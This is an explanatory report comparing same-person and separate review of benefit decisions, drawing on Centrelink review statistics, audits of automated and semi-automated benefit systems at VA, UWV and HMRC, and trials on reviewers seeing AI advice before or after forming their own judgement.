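The experts seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI rating. So an expert could fail to object to a wrong AI rating and still not adopt it. In Mrs Brandt's office, however, if the reviewer has doubts but does not object, the approval turns the draft into a decision.

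The AI also found mistakes that the experts had missed. One biology video, for example, placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one of them admitted to not knowing enough to judge it. They had rated the video separately, with no draft or AI advice to mislead them.

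## Agency records comparing same-person and separate review

The people in these experiments checked test material, and nobody's income depended on what they missed. Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, reviewed real decisions. For years, when someone disputed a decision, the official who had made it usually reconsidered it first. An authorised review officer, a senior official who had taken no part in the decision, reviewed it afterwards or, less often, instead. Centrelink recorded how long the reviews took and how often they changed the decision.

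*The Right of Review* (Asher, 2011) reported that Centrelink received 207,871 requests for review in 2009–10. Allan Asher was then the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies. The Australian National Audit Office's *Centrelink's Role in the Process of Appeal* gives a slightly lower figure for the same year, 194,000 decisions that people asked to have reviewed or appealed against. These large numbers don't make the comparison fair, because the two kinds of reviewer received different kinds of case.

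### Why the original decision-maker looked first

Australian law gives people a right to a review officer and does not require them to go back to the original decision-maker first. Centrelink added that step itself. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Centrelink's Review and Appeals System Follow-up Audit* (2007), Centrelink reasoned that the original decision-maker knew the case best, could consider new information and could fully explain the decision. Centrelink also saw the step as a quick way to fix obvious errors and limit the number of cases that reached review officers.

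Some of these reasons are better than others. The original official is the best person to explain how the decision came about, but any competent colleague can add a missing payslip to the file and recalculate the benefit.

The step had two forms. In the standard form, the original decision-maker tried to telephone the person, considered any new information and sent a letter giving the outcome. Anyone still dissatisfied had to make another request to reach a review officer. The shorter form was for people who insisted on a review officer but agreed to a quick check by the original decision-maker first. In this check, the official could contact the person only to explain a decision that was about to change. If the official did not change the decision, the case went to a review officer without a second request.

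### Slow, unchecked and hard to get past

Centrelink's procedures allowed seven days for a reconsideration, but the average was 27 days in 2004–05 and 37 days in 2005–06, when 53% took longer than seven days. The Australian National Audit Office calculated that someone who needed a reconsideration and then a separate review might wait 65 days or more on average.

The rise from 27 to 37 days probably exaggerates how much the work slowed. In January 2006, Centrelink's managers noticed a large backlog and told local offices to deal with it. The average covers only finished cases, so it goes up when officials finish old ones. Cases finished in March 2006 had taken 70 days on average, while those finished in June had taken 24. Centrelink also said that some apparent delays were recording mistakes in cases finished on time.

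Centrelink knew little about the quality of the reconsiderations. If a case then went to a review officer, the officer sent the original decision-maker a feedback sheet, but only about a quarter of cases got that far. Centrelink had no quality control for the rest. In 2005 it had accepted a recommendation to introduce some, but two years later the auditors found that it was still monitoring only how long the work took.

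By contrast, a colleague in the legal branch checked one randomly chosen decision by each review officer every month, about 5% of the officer's work. Review officers also received the tribunal's decision whenever someone appealed against one of theirs. Centrelink therefore checked the reviewers who were separate from the original decision and left most self-reviews unchecked. An earlier internal taskforce had found that many letters from original decision-makers restated the decision without giving reasons, so a reader could not tell whether a real review had taken place.

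The first step also made it harder to reach a separate reviewer. In 2007, the auditors found that Centrelink sent every request to the original decision-maker first, even when people specifically asked for a review officer or used the official form for requesting one. Anyone who lost at that stage had to ask again, and advocacy groups told the auditors that many people, especially vulnerable ones, would not. Some feared that Centrelink would treat them worse for complaining. Centrelink accepted that having to ask twice discouraged people from seeking a review officer, and gave "appeal fatigue" as one of several reasons.

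By 2009–10, the agency had begun letting people skip the original decision-maker, but Asher found that many did not understand the choice. If someone agreed to a standard reconsideration, Centrelink treated their request for a review officer as withdrawn, even if no one had explained the difference. Staff instructions described the original decision-maker as the quick and easy option and gave few reasons to prefer a review officer.

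The original decision-maker also controlled referrals to a review officer. Under the instructions in the software that guided staff through a request, no one else should refer a case unless the person had clearly said that this official should not check it. One man, whom Asher calls Mr J, asked for a review officer after losing at the first step. The call centre passed his request to the original decision-maker, who did not start the process. Mr J contacted Centrelink seven more times, and the official still did not start it after a reminder. Three and a half months after his first request, Mr J learned that the review officer had upheld the decision. A woman who asked for a review officer in 2006 waited 28 months for one. Asher took these cases from complaints, so they do not show how often such delays happened, but an agency could prevent them by not leaving the referral to the original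 decision-maker.

### How often each reviewer changed the decision

Asher also published overturn rates, which Centrelink called change rates. The table below combines them with the time each route took in 2009–10. For cases that went through both steps, the times include both but exclude any time the person took to ask for the second.

| Who reviewed the decision | Decisions changed | Finished within 7 days | Finished within 28 days |
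|---|---|---|---|
| Original decision-maker | 39% | 79% | 96% |
| Review officer, after the original decision-maker | 38% | 4% | 63% |
| Review officer only | 34% | 21% | 87% |

Original decision-makers had become much faster since 2006. They also overturned 39% of decisions, slightly more than review officers who received cases directly. That rate should have been far lower if officials nearly always defended their earlier work, so it is evidence against the simplest objection to self-review, that it is an empty formality.

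Asher applied the rates to 100 people who start with the original decision-maker. That official changes 39 decisions. Of the 100 people, 21 go on to a review officer, who changes about 8 more, so 47 people get a different decision. Among 100 people who go straight to a review officer, only 34 do. By this total alone, the two-step route looks better for claimants, though those who need both steps wait longer.

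A higher overturn rate need not mean a better review, because the rate here depends partly on new evidence. A decision can be right on the documents the official had in March and wrong once the person sends in another payslip in April. Changing it then doesn't show that the official can find their own mistakes. Centrelink believed that most changes resulted from new information, but it had no figures to confirm this or to show how many reconsiderations had corrected a basic administrative error.

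The Social Security Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against review officers' decisions, did record its reasons. New information accounted for 45.6% of the changes it made, errors of fact for 31.8% and errors of law for 13.3%. If new information accounted for the same share at the first step, about 18 of the 39 changes came from new evidence and about 21 from something else. The share could easily have been higher at that step, because it was people's first chance to send what they had forgotten. Review officers considered new information too, so the same uncertainty affects all three rows of the table.

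The shorter check should help here, because the original decision-maker could not ask the person for anything new. In these checks, officials changed 69% of decisions, far more than in reconsiderations generally. Taken literally, this would mean that officials who rechecked the same file usually found they had been wrong. Asher notes that there were few of these checks and that nobody had explained the high rate.

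The 69% may partly reflect how Centrelink counted cases. In its figures on speed, Centrelink counted a shorter check as a reconsideration only if the case ended there, mostly because the official had changed the decision. If Centrelink calculated the 69% in a similar way, it left out many checks that changed nothing. The figure is too uncertain to show that officials are good at correcting themselves.

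### Cases that had survived a first look

The original decision-maker had already reconsidered most of the cases that reached a review officer, which makes the two officials' overturn rates hard to compare. Suppose that 100 people ask for a review, 50 of the decisions are wrong, and each official corrects 80% of the errors they see. The original decision-maker corrects 40, leaving 60 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. If all 60 go to a review officer, that officer corrects 8. The overturn rates are 40% and 13%, even though both officials are equally good at correcting errors.

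Centrelink's review officers changed 38% of the cases they received after a first look, not 13%. They may have been much better than the original decision-makers, or they may have received more cases with errors. Only 21 of every 100 people went on to the second step, and those with a good case had more reason to continue. If all 10 people with an uncorrected error in the example were among those 21, the review officer would correct 8 of 21 decisions, or 38%. The assumption that both officials are equally good can therefore reproduce Centrelink's figures almost exactly.

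The figures are equally consistent with self-review working much less well. Of every 100 decisions, original decision-makers confirmed 55, and people withdrew their requests for another 6. If the 21 people who went on to a review officer were all among the 55, the other 34 stopped after losing. If those 34 stopped because they were tired or confused, and their decisions were wrong as often as those of the people who continued, review officers would have changed about 13 of them, in addition to the 8 they did change. On these assumptions, original decision-makers corrected 39 errors and left at least 21, so they caught at most about 65%.

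Which picture is more accurate depends on the people who did not seek further review, and Asher lists possible reasons on both sides. Some may have been content with a second opinion or understood the decision better once somebody explained it. Others may have lacked the strength to continue, not realised that they could, or feared that another review would leave them worse off. To find out, Centrelink could have sent review officers a random sample of the confirmed decisions, including those that nobody had challenged again. The quality control that the auditors kept asking for could have provided this.

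People whose requests went directly to a review officer may also have differed from the rest, because staff were supposed to use this route only if the person clearly said that the original decision-maker should not check the decision. These people may have been better informed, angrier after an argument with that official, or involved in more complicated disputes about debts. Complicated cases can be harder to win even with an excellent reviewer, so the 34% overturn rate does not mean that these review officers missed more errors.

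### Colleagues who stood in

The first row of the table includes some reviews that the original decision-maker did not do. If the original decision-maker was unavailable, another official at the same level could take over, and Centrelink still recorded the case as a reconsideration by the original decision-maker. Centrelink could not tell Asher how often this happened. For some kinds of decision, a specialist team did all the reviews.

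A colleague who takes over is a separate reviewer, though a less senior one than a review officer. Suppose that colleagues handled a third of the cases and changed 50% of the decisions, while the original decision-makers changed 33.5%. The combined rate would be 39%, the same as Centrelink's published rate. It would also be 39% if colleagues had changed 30% and original decision-makers 43.5%. The published rate therefore does not show whether self-review is more or less likely than separate review to change a decision.

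The Australian National Audit Office noted in 2007 that a computer generated many of Centrelink's decisions. An official who reconsiders one of these may have no earlier judgement to defend, but may rely on the same faulty data the computer used. The overturn rates combine these cases with decisions that officials reasoned out themselves, so they cannot show whether same-person or separate reviewers were better at finding errors produced by software.

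### A trial of three arrangements

In 2005, Centrelink tried to compare the alternatives directly by testing three arrangements in and around Newcastle, Adelaide and north-west Tasmania. In the first, the original decision-maker spoke to the person, changed the decision if possible and otherwise explained it. In the second, the original decision-maker checked the decision without contacting the person. Under both, the case then went to a review officer without a second request, unless the person was satisfied and withdrew. In the third, the original decision-maker only sent the documents to the review officer.

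Centrelink also surveyed people whose reviews had finished. Of the 49 respondents who had gone through the existing process, 45% rated the review as good or very good.

| | Explanation first | Silent check first | Straight to a review officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases finished | 105 | 80 | 60 |
| Decision changed | 46% | 48% | 63% |
| Decision confirmed | 44% | 49% | 25% |
| Request withdrawn | 10% | 4% | 12% |
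| Reached a review officer | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Took more than 28 days | 30% | 34% | 71% |
| Rated good or very good | 57% | 49% | 67% |

Review officers changed decisions most often under the direct route, in about 38 of 60 cases, compared with 86 of 185 under the other two arrangements combined. The gap is about 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 31 that accounts only for chance. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a gap, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

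The result is odd given the design, which makes it hard to conclude that separate reviewers find more errors. Under the first two arrangements, a review officer normally received the case if the original decision-maker did not change the decision, so a wrong decision had two chances of correction. For the same set of cases, those arrangements should have changed at least as many decisions as the direct route. Withdrawals do not explain the difference. Even if every withdrawn request had ended in a change, the first arrangement would have had a change rate of only 56% and the second about 51%.

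Something else must therefore have differed, possibly the cases or the offices that handled them. The Australian National Audit Office describes no random assignment of cases or reviewers in this trial. If the arrangements ran in different places, differences in local habits and claimants could have produced the gap. For example, a review officer in one region may have been more generous than one in another.

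Another possibility is that self-review weakened the separate review that followed. A review officer who saw that a colleague had checked the decision and found nothing wrong might have examined it less thoroughly, much as people in some of the experiments depended on a reliable first inspector. If so, self-review did harm beyond the delay. This would matter to any agency with two steps, but the trial cannot distinguish this effect from a difference between regions.

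Review officers on the direct route may also have spent more time on each case, although a queue could equally explain why 71% of these reviews took more than 28 days. People rated this route highest despite the wait. But only 27 answered, and more of them had probably got the decision they wanted, which may have affected their ratings.

Centrelink could have removed most of this doubt by randomly assigning each new request within each office to the original decision-maker, a colleague of the same rank or a review officer. People who did not know who had done each review could then have checked all the results to determine which changes were right. Neither the 2005 trial, as the auditors describe it, nor the yearly figures came from such a procedure, so Centrelink's records cannot show how much a separate reviewer improves accuracy.

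### What the replacement would have cost

After the trial, Centrelink's managers agreed in principle to replace the reconsideration with a quick check, and to send the case on automatically if the check did not settle it. At first they planned for the original decision-maker to do the check. In February 2007, after the auditors presented their early findings, the managers proposed that an uninvolved colleague do it wherever possible, with a seven-day limit.

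Centrelink estimated that the new system would cost A$39.3 million a year, A$15.3 million more than the existing one.

| | Existing system | Proposed system |
|---|---|---|
| First-step reviews a year | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| Reviews by review officers a year | 41,500 | 107,540 |
| Total cost | A$24.0 million | A$39.3 million |

The first step in the existing system cost about A$10.9 million, or A$57 a case. The rest of the budget works out to about A$314 for each case that reached a review officer. Centrelink expected the quick check to take half as long as a full reconsideration, so using a colleague for the first step would not by itself have raised costs. The extra money was for the 66,000 additional cases a year that would reach a review officer once people no longer had to ask twice.

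An agency can therefore separate the reviewer from the drafter cheaply if someone of the same rank does a short check. Having a senior specialist look at most disputed decisions costs much more, and whether that is worth the money depends on how many additional errors the specialist finds. If review officers had changed 38% of the 66,000 additional cases, the same share they changed in 2009–10 among cases that reached them after a first look, about 25,000 more people a year would have received a different decision, at roughly A$610 each. If they had changed only 10%, because most people who used to give up had weak cases, each change would have cost about A$2,300. Even the higher cost might be justified for a refused pension, but probably not for a dispute about a small debt.

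These estimates leave out the difficulty of finding enough review officers. Centrelink had about 180 and would have needed about 470 at the same workload. Staff in its area offices told the auditors that a new officer took six to twelve months to train fully. During that time, claimants would have faced either long queues, as on the direct route in the trial, or inexperienced reviewers. The estimates also leave out any savings elsewhere, such as fewer appeals to the tribunal or attempts to recover debts that people did not owe.

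The additional money had to come from the government departments whose benefits Centrelink paid, and Centrelink said in 2007 that it could not introduce the new system before 2008–09. In 2011, Asher found that reconsideration by the original decision-maker was still the most common kind of review. Centrelink told him that requests for money to employ more review officers had failed in 2003 and 2007.

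Asher's report includes Centrelink's description of another trial then under way. The agency wanted to remove the original decision-maker's check, create a single entry point for requests and handle each case according to the person's circumstances. It also planned to give better feedback to the officials who made the first decisions. This time, it designed the system to fit its existing budget. The description gives only principles, not results, so it adds nothing to the comparison of overturn rates.

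If an agency has enough senior reviewers for only some cases, it needs a rule for choosing which cases they review. Asher thought a review officer should normally do the first review, with exceptions only when they benefited the person and had their informed consent. He accepted that review officers could not take every case, and suggested giving priority to people who had no income, were homeless or had a mental illness, to complex cases, and to decisions with serious consequences. Anyone who had not knowingly agreed to another kind of review should also go straight to a review officer. Mrs Brandt would have a strong claim to one, because her evidence is disputed and she may depend on the benefit.

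## Audits of automated and semi-automated benefit decisions

Centrelink's records cover only decisions that people disputed. Auditors can also examine decisions that nobody challenged, including awards, which recipients have little reason to question. Recent investigations in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom examined four benefit systems, ranging from one in which software made the whole decision to one in which officials retyped figures from one screen to another.

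### Survivor benefits granted without an official

VA pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans who died from an injury or illness connected to their service. It began automating these claims in 2020. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes software that extracts data from documents such as the death certificate and the application, then applies fixed rules. If the claim meets every rule, the software makes the award, authorises the payment and produces the letter, and no official needs to be involved. Otherwise the claim goes to staff, so the software cannot refuse a benefit.

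When a claim goes to VA staff, one official gathers the evidence and another decides, and the official who enters the award is not allowed to authorise it as well. VA had no equivalent four-eyes check for claims that the software granted.

The inspectors examined 160 automated awards made between September 2023 and August 2024 and used them to estimate how many of about 8,100 such awards had each defect.

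| Defect | Found in the sample of 160 | Estimate for about 8,100 awards |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | All |
| Letter omitted findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | About 7,170 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | About 420 |

The inspectors used cautious lower limits instead of these central estimates and reported that at least 8,000 decisions or letters, about 98%, had a legal or procedural defect. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence and left out other evidence, such as proof that the claimant was the veteran's spouse. The missing favourable findings matter because such findings bind VA in later decisions. Other defects were trivial, such as an internal sheet with its entries in the wrong order.

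The inspectors found that the evidence supported most of the awards, so these figures do not mean that 98% were wrong, although WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) gives that impression. They estimated that wrong payments affected at least 2% of awards and totaled at least $2.7 million. Their central estimates were about 5% and $6.7 million, but these are very imprecise because they rest on only nine cases in the sample. The dollar amounts include both underpayments and overpayments, since the software sometimes missed an extra allowance for a surviving spouse who needed a caregiver.

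*A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a case in which the software approved payments totalling $22,692 two days after it began processing the claim. VA had accepted that the veteran's hypertension was connected to military service, but the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition. Linking the two would have required a medical opinion. An official might have noticed the difference by reading the certificate, but would have had no reason to object after seeing only a message that the cause of death matched an accepted condition.

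The same VA branch wrote the software's rules and reviewed the quality of the automated decisions. Reviewers used a checklist to see whether the software had extracted data wrongly, departed from its rules or reached a wrong result because of a defect. Unlike the checklist for manual claims, this one did not cover whether the decision summarised all the evidence. It also left out the favourable findings, so a letter could lack something the law requires and still pass. Reviewers from outside the branch would not have solved this problem if they had used the same checklist.

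In April 2020, an analyst reported in VA's defect-tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The branch closed the report the same month without changing anything, reasoning that it was enough to list the certificate in the decision and the application in the letter. The VA Office of Inspector General found the same omission in decisions made more than three years later, and similar errors in another 20 decisions from September and October 2025.

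VA agreed to revise the checklist but said it would never match the one for manual claims, which is used to find variation between people that rule-based software does not have. That is a good reason to check fewer automated decisions, since a single letter can reveal a faulty rule, but not to check fewer things in each letter. VA also maintained that its automated decisions met all legal requirements, although staff in the responsible branch had agreed with the inspectors about the missing findings. It planned to improve the letters by the end of October 2026.

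The inspectors did not draw a matching sample of manual awards, so their work cannot show whether the four-eyes check prevented errors. Manual decisions probably had at least one of the same defects. Staff told the inspectors that officials, like the software, often wrote a short explanation of an award when VA's procedures required a long one. After the inspectors presented their findings in March 2025, VA dropped that requirement for both kinds of decision.

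### A summary for the official who decides

In December 2021, VA introduced another software tool, Automated Decision Support, which prepares disability claims for an official to decide. It works much like the system in Mrs Brandt's office. KSL, an American news outlet, published an investigation of the tool by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. The tool collects a veteran's medical and service records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. It also checks whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, orders a medical examination. The official uses the summary as a reference when deciding how severe the condition is and whether military service caused it. Automation bias could therefore lead the official to overlook a gap in the summary or a missing examination.

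VA has a legal duty to help veterans obtain evidence, and it counts failures to do so when a veteran challenges a decision. The count rose from over 66,000 in the 2021 fiscal year to over 329,000 in 2026. VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, attributed the increase to veterans taking more refusals to higher-level review by a different official. The number taken to review quadrupled between 2020 and 2026.

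Slaven's explanation could account for about three-quarters of the increase. If the number of reviews had quadrupled from its 2021 level and errors found per review had stayed the same, the count would have reached about 264,000. The rest of the increase would require about 25% more errors found per review. This calculation is rough because Slaven's comparison starts a year earlier, in 2020. If the number of reviews was already growing between 2020 and 2021, it grew less than fourfold afterwards, and errors found per review rose by more than 25%.

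The share of decisions that reviewers sent back for more evidence and reconsideration rose from about 23% in 2021 to 35% in 2026. A larger number of reviews does not in itself explain this rise, and Slaven did not address it when The Beam asked. The rise could have causes unrelated to the tool. Veterans with strong cases may have become more likely to ask for a review, or reviewers may have become stricter. Congress also extended benefits to more veterans exposed to toxic substances in 2022, which may have brought in claims whose evidence was harder to gather. The published figures do not separate software errors from human ones, and they include conditions for which VA does not use the tool. The Beam also gives no yearly totals of decided claims, so its figures cannot show whether errors became more common among all decisions.

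VA's own quality figures are more favorable. In April 2026, Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, told Congress that accuracy over the previous 12 months was close to 94%, the highest in two years but below VA's target of 96%. Both sets of figures could be correct, because the 94% comes from a sample that included approvals, while the reviews cover only decisions that veterans disputed. VA also measures accuracy separately for each medical condition. If a claim has five conditions and each decision has a 94% chance of being right, all five will be right only about 73% of the time, assuming errors are independent.

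Individual appeals show more clearly how the tool can contribute to an error. In a 2025 case, an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's treatment records. VA had refused the asthma claim without arranging an examination, and the judge sent it back. Staff at three VA offices also told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool frequently misses details. These accounts show that a summary can be incomplete and that an official may not correct it, but not how often this happens or whether officials would make fewer mistakes if they gathered the evidence themselves.

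VA could investigate this with its own records, because it extended the tool to more offices and conditions over several years. It could measure how the share of decisions that reviewers sent back changed after the tool was introduced, and compare that with the change over the same period where the tool was not yet in use. If the share rose only where the tool was introduced, the tool would be a likely cause. This comparison may not remain possible for long, since VA plans to use the tool for 90% of all claims by the end of 2027.

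### Manual errors in Dutch disability benefits

Dutch employees who are still ill after two years can claim a disability benefit under a law called the WIA. UWV, the agency responsible, made far more errors in new awards from 2020 onwards. *Fouten bij WIA-uitkeringen* (2025), a report by the Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), describes many errors that had little to do with automated advice.

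Three people handle each claim. A doctor assesses whether the claimant can work. A labour expert then compares what the claimant could still earn with what they would be earning if they were not ill, and anyone who has lost less than 35% gets no benefit. A process officer calculates the claimant's previous wage, which determines the amount of the benefit. Because each has a different task, involving three people does not mean that a second person checks any of their judgements.

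Officials worked with more than ten computer systems, some outdated. The systems were not connected, so officials had to retype data, and they used their own spreadsheets for calculations the systems could not do. Until 2022, the wage data UWV received also left out certain flexible benefits, so officials asked claimants for the missing figures and added them by hand or in a home-made spreadsheet. Mistyped wages and faulty spreadsheets count as manual errors because the official is not following wrong advice from a system, although poor software made such errors more likely.

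For years, the program for calculating wages displayed warnings to check figures that needed no checking, because nobody had updated the warnings when the rules changed. The Algemene Rekenkamer does not separate manual errors from software errors, but it reports UWV's estimate that 13% of about 252,000 new benefits between 2020 and 2024 had a mistake in the wage calculation, with a range from 5.6% to 15.5%. At least 16,385 people received too little. Their average loss was €2,745 before tax over the whole period, and some lost roughly €25,000. Because of a separate mistake in the labour expert's step, UWV wrongly refused a benefit to about 400 people and wrongly awarded one to about 1,600.

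UWV had two kinds of review, but neither was a four-eyes check on every decision. Colleagues were supposed to review one another's work, but this peer review was not in place everywhere between 2020 and 2024. Advisers in UWV's districts also checked samples of assessments. In 2020, under its pandemic plan, UWV moved these advisers to casework and left a team of national auditors to check far fewer files.

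| Year | Assessments checked | Correct | Unclear | Incorrect | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,376 | 87% | 8% | 5% | District advisers |
| 2020 | 723 | 51% | 18% | 31% | National auditors |
| 2021 | 183 | 42% | 29% | 29% | National auditors |
| 2022 | 240 | 37% | 29% | 34% | National auditors |
| 2023 | 114 | 52% | 25% | 23% | Both |
| 2024 | 132 | 63% | 23% | 14% | District advisers |

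An assessment counted as unclear if the doctor or labour expert had not explained it well enough for a checker to follow, so an unclear assessment might still have been correct.

The jump from 5% to 31% coincided with the change of checkers. The national auditors may have found more errors because they were stricter or less close to the officials they checked. They also selected their files differently and, from 2020 to 2022, looked only at awards. The Algemene Rekenkamer warns that the yearly percentages are not comparable, but still considers the rise in errors worrying. UWV could have had both groups check the same files to find out how much of the jump came from the change of checkers.

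UWV's quality and finance staff repeatedly reported that officials were making too many errors. The finance department warned managers and the board about this in late 2020. In September 2021, it explained that the errors affected who received a benefit, how much they received and for how long. In April 2022, it told the board that errors occurred even in basic parts of the work. The board said that preventing errors was a high priority and agreed to discuss them again, but did not do so until October 2023.

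Some managers played down the problems as small or administrative, and there were too few checks to show which errors occurred where. For two years, the director of the division that made the errors also sat on UWV's board as the member responsible for that division. The court of audit regards this double role as a design flaw. It resembles self-review, since the board member had to judge warnings about work he or she also managed.

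UWV reported every year that almost 100% of its spending on these benefits was lawful, which made the warnings easier to dismiss. But that figure counted only the incorrect part of a payment as an error, so a benefit of €1,000 that was €10 too high counted as 99% correct. It also generally excluded errors from earlier years, although wage errors usually arise when a benefit starts and can continue for as long as it lasts. Fewer than 10% of the benefits in payment had started in the year under review. An agency's lawfulness figure can therefore be accurate but a poor measure of how many people receive the wrong amount.

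Despite the errors, the number of people who objected to their assessment did not increase. Those who did object usually disputed how disabled they were, not how UWV had calculated the amount. The rules are so complicated that few people could have checked the calculation. Officials did not notice that they were making more mistakes either. Mrs Brandt can recognise that her refusal is wrong because she knows that she cannot walk 100 metres on most days, but someone whose benefit rests on an incorrect wage calculation may never think to ask for a reconsideration.

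The Algemene Rekenkamer attributes the rise in errors to the reduction in quality checks, working from home, shorter training and changes in how UWV calculated wages. It based this on documents and about 70 interviews. Even in 2019, checkers examined only about 4% of the roughly 60,000 new claims, so the reduction in checks cannot have raised errors mainly by letting through mistakes that checkers would otherwise have corrected. The loss of feedback is a more plausible explanation, because officials who no longer hear about a mistake may go on making it. But several of these changes happened at the same time, so it is not clear from the audit how much each contributed.

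UWV accepts in its *Jaarverslag 2025* that its quality management needs improvement, and describes a new programme that includes common quality standards. It began introducing a stricter check of assessments in late 2024.

### A missing payroll check in British child benefit

The UK tax authority, HMRC, used travel records to find people who were still claiming child benefit after moving abroad. The Home Office compared claimants' details with airline data and flagged those who appeared to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The data had known weaknesses. They recorded intended trips, so someone who cancelled could appear to have left. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland could appear not to have returned.

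During a pilot in 2024, experienced staff checked each flagged claimant against payroll records before contacting anyone. If the records showed continuing employment in the United Kingdom, HMRC usually left the claim alone. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) confirms that HMRC removed this initial check when it expanded the exercise in August 2025. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff but had to use temporary staff instead, and judged the check too complicated for them. It moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after it had already suspended the claimant's payments.

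Dan Tomlinson, a Treasury minister, also confirmed the removal in a written answer to Parliament, *Child Benefit* (2026). He said HMRC had made the change at an operational level to streamline the process, and had apologised for it.

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries before it paused in October 2025. Claimants exposed the problem by phoning HMRC and speaking to journalists. National Audit Office figures allow a rough comparison with the pilot.

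| Per 100 flagged claimants | Pilot | First expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by the payroll check before suspension | 12 | 0 |
| Suspended although later found eligible | About 34 | About 59 |
| Found ineligible | 54 | 38 |

About 25 more eligible people per 100 had their payments suspended. If the payroll check had again removed 12 per 100, its absence would explain about half of the increase. Other changes probably contributed. The expansion used five years of travel data instead of one. HMRC also later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have counted some ineligible people as eligible.

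The payroll records were useful because they came from a different source than the flight data. A second temporary official looking at the same flight data would have seen the same apparent departure, much as participants in the experiments with shared advice often missed the same errors. Staff also had to be competent to judge whether a payroll entry showed work in the United Kingdom. Nobody tested what a second official would have added, so the case does not show whether the separate source or the competence of the staff matters more. HMRC restored the initial check when it restarted the exercise in March 2026, and gave people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments.

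### What audits can show about causes

Auditors can most easily find the cause of a wrong decision when software follows fixed rules. If a rule treats hypertension and pulmonary hypertension as the same condition, an auditor can trace a wrong payment to that rule and predict the same mistake in similar claims. When an official decides after reading a summary, the auditor also has to find out whether the official relied on the summary, looked at the full record or would have made the mistake anyway, and the finished decision seldom includes that information.

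These cases therefore provide less evidence about automation bias than their subject might suggest. No official took part in the automated survivor awards, so nobody could have trusted the software too much. In the Netherlands, many of the errors arose because the software gave officials too little help. British officials did act on a faulty data match, but HMRC's procedure required them to suspend payments before looking for other evidence. Only Automated Decision Support has the arrangement that caused the error in Mrs Brandt's claim, and its link to errors is the least certain.

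Audits can also make a second check look less useful than it is. Auditors usually examine decisions after the agency has issued them. By then, reviewers have corrected the errors they caught, and only the ones they missed remain in the file. If reviewers had corrected 900 of 1,000 errors, an auditor who saw only the issued decisions would find the other 100 but could not calculate that reviewers had caught 90%. To make that rate calculable, the agency would have to keep the original drafts and record what each reviewer changed.

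The cases are not typical either, since auditors and journalists tend to investigate systems that are already in trouble. A comparison group would help. If the American inspectors had also examined 160 manual awards from the same year, using the same list of defects, they could have reported whether claims that had a four-eyes check contained fewer errors than those that no official had seen.

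## Trials of ways to review a single decision

Audits compare offices that differ in many ways. In a trial, researchers can change one feature of a review, such as when the reviewer sees the advice, and keep the rest the same. None of the trials below used benefit claims. Their participants' tasks included reading X-rays, checking medicines and choosing ingredients for a meal. The participants nearly always had the original evidence, whereas Mrs Brandt's first reviewer had only a summary.

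### Four arrangements for one claim

Her office already uses the simplest arrangement. The reviewer reads the letter, the summary and the proposed refusal, then approves the letter or sends it back. The reviewer sees page 41 only if they open the file.

In a blind review, the reviewer sees Mrs Brandt's form and her 64-page file, but not the summary, the proposed outcome or the letter. The reviewer reads the evidence and records whether Mrs Brandt qualifies and why. The software then compares this conclusion with the draft. If they match, the letter goes out, and if they differ, somebody has to choose between them. The reviewer now has a fair chance of reading the physiotherapist's note to the end, but gets no help from the system's advice when it is right.

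In a provisional-answer design, the reviewer also starts by reading the file and recording a first conclusion, ideally with the page that supports it. The software shows its advice and the draft only after that, and the reviewer may then keep or change the conclusion. A reviewer who has found page 41 will see that the summary left something out, while one who has missed a document can still learn of it from the summary.

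In the fourth arrangement, two officials decide the claim separately. If one would award the benefit and the other would refuse it, a third official reads the file and both sets of reasons, then decides. If both overlook page 41, they both refuse the claim and the third official never sees it.

### Answering before or after the advice

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested a provisional-answer design on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw an AI system's estimates beside the X-ray from the start. The other eight answered first, then saw the estimates and could revise their answers. The system put a red triangle next to any finding it rated at least 60% likely.

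The radiologists who saw the estimates from the start agreed with the system on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. Both figures are high mainly because most findings were absent from most X-rays. The system's influence is clearer near the 60% threshold. Radiologists who saw the estimates from the start reported 20% of the findings just below it and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%, so the red triangle seems to have influenced them less.

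Answering first had a cost, however. The table shows how often the radiologists were right about findings on which experts seldom disagree.

| | System correct | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the estimates at once | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that answering first improves overall accuracy only if the system is wrong on more than a third of findings. In the study, it was wrong on 6%. The figures are imprecise, especially the 66%, and the calculation counts every error equally. An agency may consider wrongly refusing a disability benefit worse than wrongly granting one. But the direction of the result is plausible, because people who resist advice will also resist some good advice.

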